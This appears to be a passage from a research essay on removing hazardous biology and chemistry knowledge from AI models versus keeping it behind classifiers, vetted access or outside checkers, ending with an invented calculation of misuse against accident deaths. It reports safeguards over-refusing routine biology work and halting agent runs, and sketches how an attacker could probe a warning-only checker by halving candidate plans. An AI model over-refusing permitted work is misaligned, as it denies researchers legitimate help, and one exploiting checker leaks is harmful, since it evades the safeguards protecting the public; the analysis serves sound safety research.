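Separating labelled data more precisely could make an agent worse at noticing danger. A perfect method would remove everything the model learned only from text labelled hazardous and keep everything else. Suppose the only training text that explains why ether becomes more dangerous as it evaporates is a report on a flask of old ether that exploded, and that report is labelled hazardous. The perfect method would remove the explanation, while a less precise one might leave some of it behind.

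Finer labels would solve only part of the problem. The report might describe how the researcher prepared a compound, how peroxides built up in the bottle, and how a test strip would have revealed them. If the whole report has one label, the model keeps or loses all three. Labelling each sentence would let a developer remove the preparation method and keep the advice about the test strip. The sentence about peroxides would still be hard to classify, because it might help both an attacker and an agent that has to recognise the same hazard in an unfamiliar solvent.

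Poor labels and entangled knowledge can produce the same test results. The 20-point drop in biology and health after REX might mean that the model can't separate these subjects from hazardous biology, or only that nobody labelled them as worth keeping. Researchers could find out by running REX again with biosafety papers labelled as harmless. If the model then kept the protective knowledge and still lost the hazardous knowledge, labelling was the problem, and premise 4 would be weaker than the existing results suggest.

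REX would also suit a before-and-after test of hazard recognition, because two versions of a model can share every weight except those in the copied experts and their part of the router. Researchers would need a control to check that deleting randomly chosen experts doesn't have the same effect. When Jin and colleagues ran such a control for exam questions on Intern-S2, deleting random experts left the WMDP score at about 79%, while deleting the copied ones lowered it to 64.3%, before any use of RMU.

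None of these projects tested hazard recognition. SGTM and GRAM measured text prediction, and REX used exam questions, mathematics problems and instruction-following tasks. OBU measured exam scores and compliance. Their retain sets probably included some safety advice, since Wikipedia and educational websites contain plenty of it, but nobody selected accident reports or safety manuals to make sure the models kept that knowledge.

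The labels mostly record whether a text could be misused, or just its subject. To protect against accidents as well, someone would have to judge whether an agent that had never learned a given text would miss a danger. Biosafety officers and chemists could probably judge this better than the security experts who decide what would help an attacker. Developers could then remove text that helps only attackers and keep text that matters only for safety. The amount of text that does both would show how far premise 4 still holds when the labels are good.

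Developers might rewrite some of that text in a careful, explanatory way, as in *Safety Pretraining*. A rewritten ether report could keep the bottle's age, the evaporation and the explosion but leave out how to prepare the compound. This would preserve the warning for ether. It might also help an agent with a solvent that no report mentions, depending on how much of the chemistry it still explains.

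## Keeping the knowledge and controlling who can use it

Premise 5 is that nothing outside the model makes up for the removed knowledge. A developer who wants to avoid the loss has two broad options. One is to leave the knowledge in the model and control who can use it, with automatic filters or identity checks. The other is to remove it from the agent that does the work and supply warnings from outside, through a better-informed model or safety documents.

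### Classifiers around a fully informed model

A company that runs a model on its own servers can use smaller AI systems, called classifiers, to read the model's incoming requests and its answers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes this arrangement for the model Claude Fable 5. When the biology classifier fires, the system has Opus 5, a model less capable in biology, answer the request instead.

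The main model keeps everything it has learned, including its protective knowledge. Safeguards seem to reduce its performance only slightly outside the guarded subjects. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards that limit it in risky areas, while Mythos is available only to vetted organisations. On a test of agents doing scientific research, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened.

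Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards at Anthropic, has explained why the company preferred classifiers to data filtering for chemical and biological weapons. Narrow filters had relatively small effects on what the models could do. Broad filters would probably have had to remove so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists. Wei also expected agents to increasingly get around any filter by doing their own research. O'Brien replied that Wei had left out important details, such as how carefully Anthropic built its filters and whether it replaced the discarded documents with harmless ones about biology.

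Classifiers leave the hazardous knowledge in the model, where anyone who gets past them or steals the weights can use it. Anthropic pays outsiders to report general methods of bypassing its classifiers, and has contractors watch public forums and black markets for signs of such methods or leaked credentials. A model that never learned the material doesn't need this constant defence.

### Legitimate work that classifiers block

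Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, including many that were very likely harmless, because it wanted a wide safety margin. An update in August 2026 reduced the number of biology-related requests switched to Opus 5 by about 85% in the company's tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

Toxicology is partly protective knowledge, since it covers what dose of a substance harms people and what the first symptoms are. If a Fable agent working in a drug laboratory had a toxicology question, the less capable Opus 5 would probably have to answer it. The laboratory would then get weaker help at the step where it most needed expertise, though Opus 5 might well be good enough.

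In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) measured how well current safeguards separate legitimate biology from dangerous biology. They wrote 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional ones that conceal a hazard, then ran them on 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it act as an agent. The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly all refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones.

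Most refusals came from the provider's filter, before the model had done any reasoning. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model declined another 4%. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters react mainly to wording. One routine task asks for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenom, but the word "toxin" could set off a filter. One hazardous task asks for help producing a protein described only in an attached file, so the agent has to inspect the sequence to discover that the protein is toxic.

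A researcher who had picked the wrong file, or who didn't know what the protein did, might send the same request as in the second task by accident. A filter that looks for suspicious words would let it through, so the researcher's safety would depend on whether the agent examined the sequence and recognised the danger. Classifiers can preserve the knowledge an agent needs for this, but they don't ensure that the agent uses it.

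Refusals can also interrupt an agent halfway through a job. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) point out in *RefusalBench* that one refusal ends a whole chain of automated steps. If each of 20 steps had an independent 5% chance of a refusal, an agent would finish only 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of its runs. Weidener and colleagues gave 19 models the same 141 protein-design prompts, and refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

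Models that refused more often were not always better at separating the risk levels. Grok 4.20 ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate but separated them best, scoring 0.787 on Youden's J, which is the share of cases a test rightly flags minus the share it wrongly flags. This measure counts refusing a dual-use prompt as correct, although one such prompt asks for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin and could lead to a treatment.

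Developers may be able to fix overblocking. *BioTIER* (2026), a comparison of 52 models, found that a model can refuse more dangerous questions without refusing more biology questions in general. Most of the models answered the large majority of harmless questions. Anthropic's 85% reduction also suggests that the early filters were much broader than necessary.

### Fuller access for vetted users

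Developers can relax the filters for people whose identity and work they have checked. In April 2026, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that OpenAI was moving away from restricting what its models can do and towards verifying who uses them. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows what this means in practice, with two requests about a publicly known software flaw:

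- A user asks for a working demonstration of the flaw, to check that a repair has succeeded. The default GPT-5.5 declines, though it may offer a tool that detects affected versions. A vetted user gets the demonstration.
- A user asks to run the attack against a live system. GPT-5.5 declines even for the vetted user, while GPT-5.5-Cyber, which requires stronger verification, carries it out.

OpenAI trained the first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much more capable. The default model therefore probably knows most of what GPT-5.5-Cyber does, and can use that knowledge to notice flaws in the code it writes.

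Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, for defensive work, authorised break-in tests and tests of critical systems such as power grids. Individuals can apply only for the defensive tier. The two higher tiers require evidence such as professional certifications or a record of past work, and the US government helps review applications for the highest. The safeguards may still block permitted work by approved users.

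OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes an access scheme for organisations. Approved uses include vaccine development and biosafety, and applicants must name someone to monitor insider threats. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* argues for such schemes on the grounds that people who defend against biological threats need tools as powerful as the threats.

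That is also the idea behind differential access, a strategy that a June 2025 proposal set out for cybersecurity. Developers would promote wide use of low-risk abilities, manage access to riskier ones, and deny the most dangerous to everyone except a few selected defenders. The proposal warns that withholding an ability from all defenders could leave them unprepared when attackers obtain it elsewhere. It also acknowledges that schools, hospitals and water utilities are frequent targets but often lack basic security tools. Developers could help them indirectly by giving priority to defenders who protect others, such as the companies that supply their software.

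O'Brien has suggested combining vetted access with data filtering. A developer would train one model on filtered data and then make two versions of it. The general version would serve more than 99% of users and might know biology up to about the first year of a PhD. The developer would train the specialist version further on the material the filter had removed, and restrict that version to registered users, such as biologists. An attacker who broke through the general version's safeguards would gain much less, because the model would lack the hazardous knowledge. But the general version's agents would also know less that could help them recognise a hazard, whereas Fable's agents have the same knowledge as Mythos's.

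Vetting fails when an approved user turns out to be malicious, an outsider steals an approved account, or someone hides who they are. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes users who got around geographic restrictions and obscured the purpose of their work. Anthropic cut off their access without knowing whether they intended harm. A developer can rarely establish intent in biology, so it has to judge people by signs such as concealment.

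### Accidents among unvetted users

Vetting sorts people by how likely they are to misuse a model, but people who mean no harm can also have accidents. Anthropic said in 2025 that it considered an organisation's legitimacy, its compliance with the company's policies and its information security before exempting users from the classifiers. OpenAI's biology scheme aims to exclude "actors without a legitimate scientific need". Under either scheme, an honest but careless chemist could get access while a careful hobbyist could be refused.

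If a developer removes hazardous knowledge from the public version of a model, unvetted users get the agents with the least knowledge of danger. Those users may also have the fewest other safeguards. A student in a community laboratory has no safety officer on site, and a small firm may have no one who can tell that an agent's plan is wrong.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which acknowledges that the standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some researchers, considers an institution's biosafety controls when vetting applicants. This is a sensible way to choose whom to trust with dangerous instructions, but it sends the better-informed agents to the laboratories that were already the safest.

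Defenders of vetting can reply that the riskiest work mostly happens in institutions that a developer can vet. Few people outside such institutions handle dangerous viruses or run a power grid. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about 200 organisations had access to Mythos, in industries including power and healthcare. If most of the worst accidents would happen in places like these, giving them fuller access would prevent much of the harm, even though it left out nearly everyone else.

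The reply is convincing for pathogens and power grids. It is weaker for chemistry, because old solvents are as dangerous in a school as in a research institute, and weaker still for software, because anyone can put a faulty program online. It is also based on where the dangerous materials are, and includes no count of where agents have accidents.

However, noticing most everyday hazards takes knowledge that developers have no reason to remove. The public version can keep the warning about ether, and Anthropic's generally available models can still review code and repair known flaws. The objection is strongest for unvetted users who do specialised work, such as a new biotechnology company without the track record a vetting team looks for. It is also stronger against O'Brien's arrangement than against classifiers, which leave the knowledge in the public model.

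### An informed checker that only gives warnings

A developer could give unvetted users some of the benefit of hazardous knowledge without letting them query a model that has it. A restricted agent would write down each step before taking it, and a model with the knowledge would read the step and return either permission to proceed or a warning. With a method like GRAM, which can switch modules on and off, the agent and the checker could be two configurations of one model.

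Anthropic's rules for security firms already allow people to divide work in a similar way. In what the company calls a managed service, a firm's staff use the less restricted Claude on a customer's behalf. The customer never prompts the model or sees its raw output, and receives only finished work the staff have reviewed.

Separate review can make agents much safer, even when the reviewer is a second copy of the same model. A reviewer that knew more than the agent might also catch hazards the agent never learned about.

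Wintermute and colleagues came closer to testing an informed checker in a second version of their experiment, where models only had to judge whether each biology task was acceptable and give a reason. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly flagged between 14.5% and 19.6% of the concealed hazards, compared with 13% when they had to carry out the tasks. Wintermute and colleagues call these estimates preliminary because the filters blocked so many runs that few real judgements remained.

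The filters also blocked the checkers. In one set-up, GPT-5.5 refused 60% of the routine tasks, and two-thirds of those refusals came from the filter before the model could respond. A provider would therefore have to exempt a checker from its ordinary safeguards, or the checker would fail on the material it was meant to assess.

A checker also has to avoid constant false alarms. *BioFirewall* (2026), a system that screens agents' plans for biological designs, refused none of 288 legitimate plans. The paper gives 1.03% as the upper limit on the true refusal rate for such plans, because a system with that rate would still have a 5% chance of passing all 288 (0.9897²⁸⁸ ≈ 0.05). This calculation assumes the plans are independent, but they were variations on fixed templates, so plans written in a researcher's own words might be refused more often. The test also doesn't measure how many dangerous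 plans the system catches, since a checker that approved every plan would also refuse none of the legitimate ones.

An informed checker can still miss a hazard if the agent doesn't tell it enough. The agent with the old bottle of ether might write "evaporate the solvent to dryness" and leave out the bottle's age because it doesn't know age matters. The checker would then have to ask which solvent it was and how long the bottle had been open. Giving the checker the laboratory's inventory and a view of the bench would be more reliable, since the agent would no longer decide which facts to report.

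A checker's warnings can leak hazardous knowledge. Suppose one of 64 possible changes would make a virus more dangerous, and an attacker doesn't know which. The attacker could submit a plan containing 32 of the changes and see whether the checker objected. If each answer showed which half contained the dangerous change, the attacker could keep halving the candidates and find it after six plans. Real biology is messier, and a plan with 32 changes would look odd, but even a yes-or-no answer can reveal useful information.

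A provider could limit the number of plans users can submit, watch for users who submit many slight variations, and make the warnings vague. "Ask a biosafety officer to review this step" reveals less than an explanation of what might go wrong. It is also less useful, because the agent can't correct its plan from the warning alone and somebody has to be available to review it. For ether, a full explanation would do little harm, so the provider could reserve vague warnings for subjects where the explanation would be hazardous.

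### Safety documents supplied during the work

A laboratory could instead give the restricted agent the relevant safety data sheet, the supplier's summary of a product's hazards and precautions. These sheets are public, so supplying them reveals almost nothing new. O'Brien and colleagues' test with abstracts suggests that a filtered model could use them, but an attacker could give it a weapons paper in the same way.

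The simplest version lets the agent search for a sheet whenever it suspects a danger, but this fails if the agent lacks the knowledge it would need to become suspicious. Instead, before each step, a program could look up every chemical named in the instruction and insert the passages on storage, heating and disposal. The agent would then read about peroxides whether or not it suspected anything. The program would need to recognise that "hydrogen chloride in ether" contains ether, and the agent would still have to connect the passage with the date on the bottle.

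Automatic lookup works poorly for hazards that come from combinations. A laboratory with 200 chemicals has 19,900 possible pairs. Most safety sheets list only groups of substances to keep apart, so the agent may have to work out that a product belongs to one of those groups. A compound the laboratory made itself may have no sheet.

Giving a model more text doesn't always help, as LabSafety Bench found with retrieved manual passages. A short rule for a particular step, such as "do not evaporate until a peroxide test is negative", would probably help more than a whole chapter. Vetted institutions could use their fuller models to write such rules, have people check them, and publish them for everyone else's agents. Unvetted users would then get some of the benefit without access to the fuller models, at least for hazards someone had foreseen.

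### Why open-weight models are different

A developer can't control access to an open-weight model after releasing it, because users can run it without the classifier and have no account to suspend. Asking for identification before the download wouldn't help for long, since one approved user could share the file with anyone. So the developer has to decide before release what the file should contain.

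Warnings from an outside checker can still help prevent accidents with such a model. An attacker would disconnect the checker, but a laboratory that wants to avoid an explosion has good reason to keep it connected. The laboratory could run an open-weight agent with some hazardous knowledge removed and pay for a hosted model to check the agent's plans. Removal would make the released model less useful to attackers, and the checker would make up for some of what careful users lose.

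### A hypothetical comparison of misuse and accidents

Whether removal is worthwhile depends on whether it prevents more harm from misuse than it adds through accidents. All the numbers in this calculation are invented, and it counts only deaths:

- Misuse deaths prevented per year = q · r · D
- Accident deaths added per year = N · d · (1 − c) · f

Here q is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that happens only because this model has the knowledge, r is the share of that chance that removal eliminates, and D is the number of deaths the catastrophe would cause. N is the number of hazards agents meet in a year, and d is the drop in the share of those hazards on which they stop. Outside checks catch a share c of the extra misses, and each remaining miss has a chance f of killing someone.

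Suppose that a catastrophe would kill 100,000 people and that removing the hazardous knowledge halves its probability. If the annual probability without removal is 1 in 100,000 for a hosted model with good access control, removal prevents 0.00001 × 0.5 × 100,000 = 0.5 expected deaths a year. If the probability is ten times higher for an open-weight model, removal prevents 5 expected deaths a year.

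For accidents, suppose agents meet 10,000 hazards a year and removal cuts the share they know about from 98% to 70%. If capable agents think of and act on 95% of the hazards they know, d is 0.28 × 0.95 = 0.266, which means 2,660 extra misses. If outside checks catch 80% of these, 532 remain. If each of those has a 1 in 500 chance of causing a death, they add about 1.1 deaths a year. Removal causes fewer extra misses for less capable agents that act on only 14% of the hazards they know.

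| Invented case | Misuse deaths prevented | Accident deaths added | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, capable agents, outside checks | 0.5 | 1.1 | Keep the knowledge |
| Hosted model, less capable agents, outside checks | 0.5 | 0.2 | Remove it |
| Open-weight model, capable agents, outside checks | 5 | 1.1 | Remove it |
| Open-weight model, capable agents, no outside checks | 5 | 5.3 | About even |

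The answer changes easily. The first case assumes a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe, but removal becomes the better choice if the chance is above about 1 in 47,000, and nobody can estimate such a chance that precisely. Someone who thinks deaths in a single catastrophe are worse than the same number spread over many accidents would choose removal at a lower chance. But if attackers can already download an equally capable model with the same knowledge, q is close to zero and removal adds accidents for almost no benefit.

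A narrower removal could be worthwhile even for the hosted model. If a developer removed only weapons recipes and advice on avoiding detection, the share of hazards covered by agents' knowledge might fall from 98% to 96%. With the same outside checks, capable agents would then cause about 0.08 extra deaths a year. Eliminating just a tenth of the misuse risk would prevent 0.1 deaths a year, so the removal would still save lives overall.
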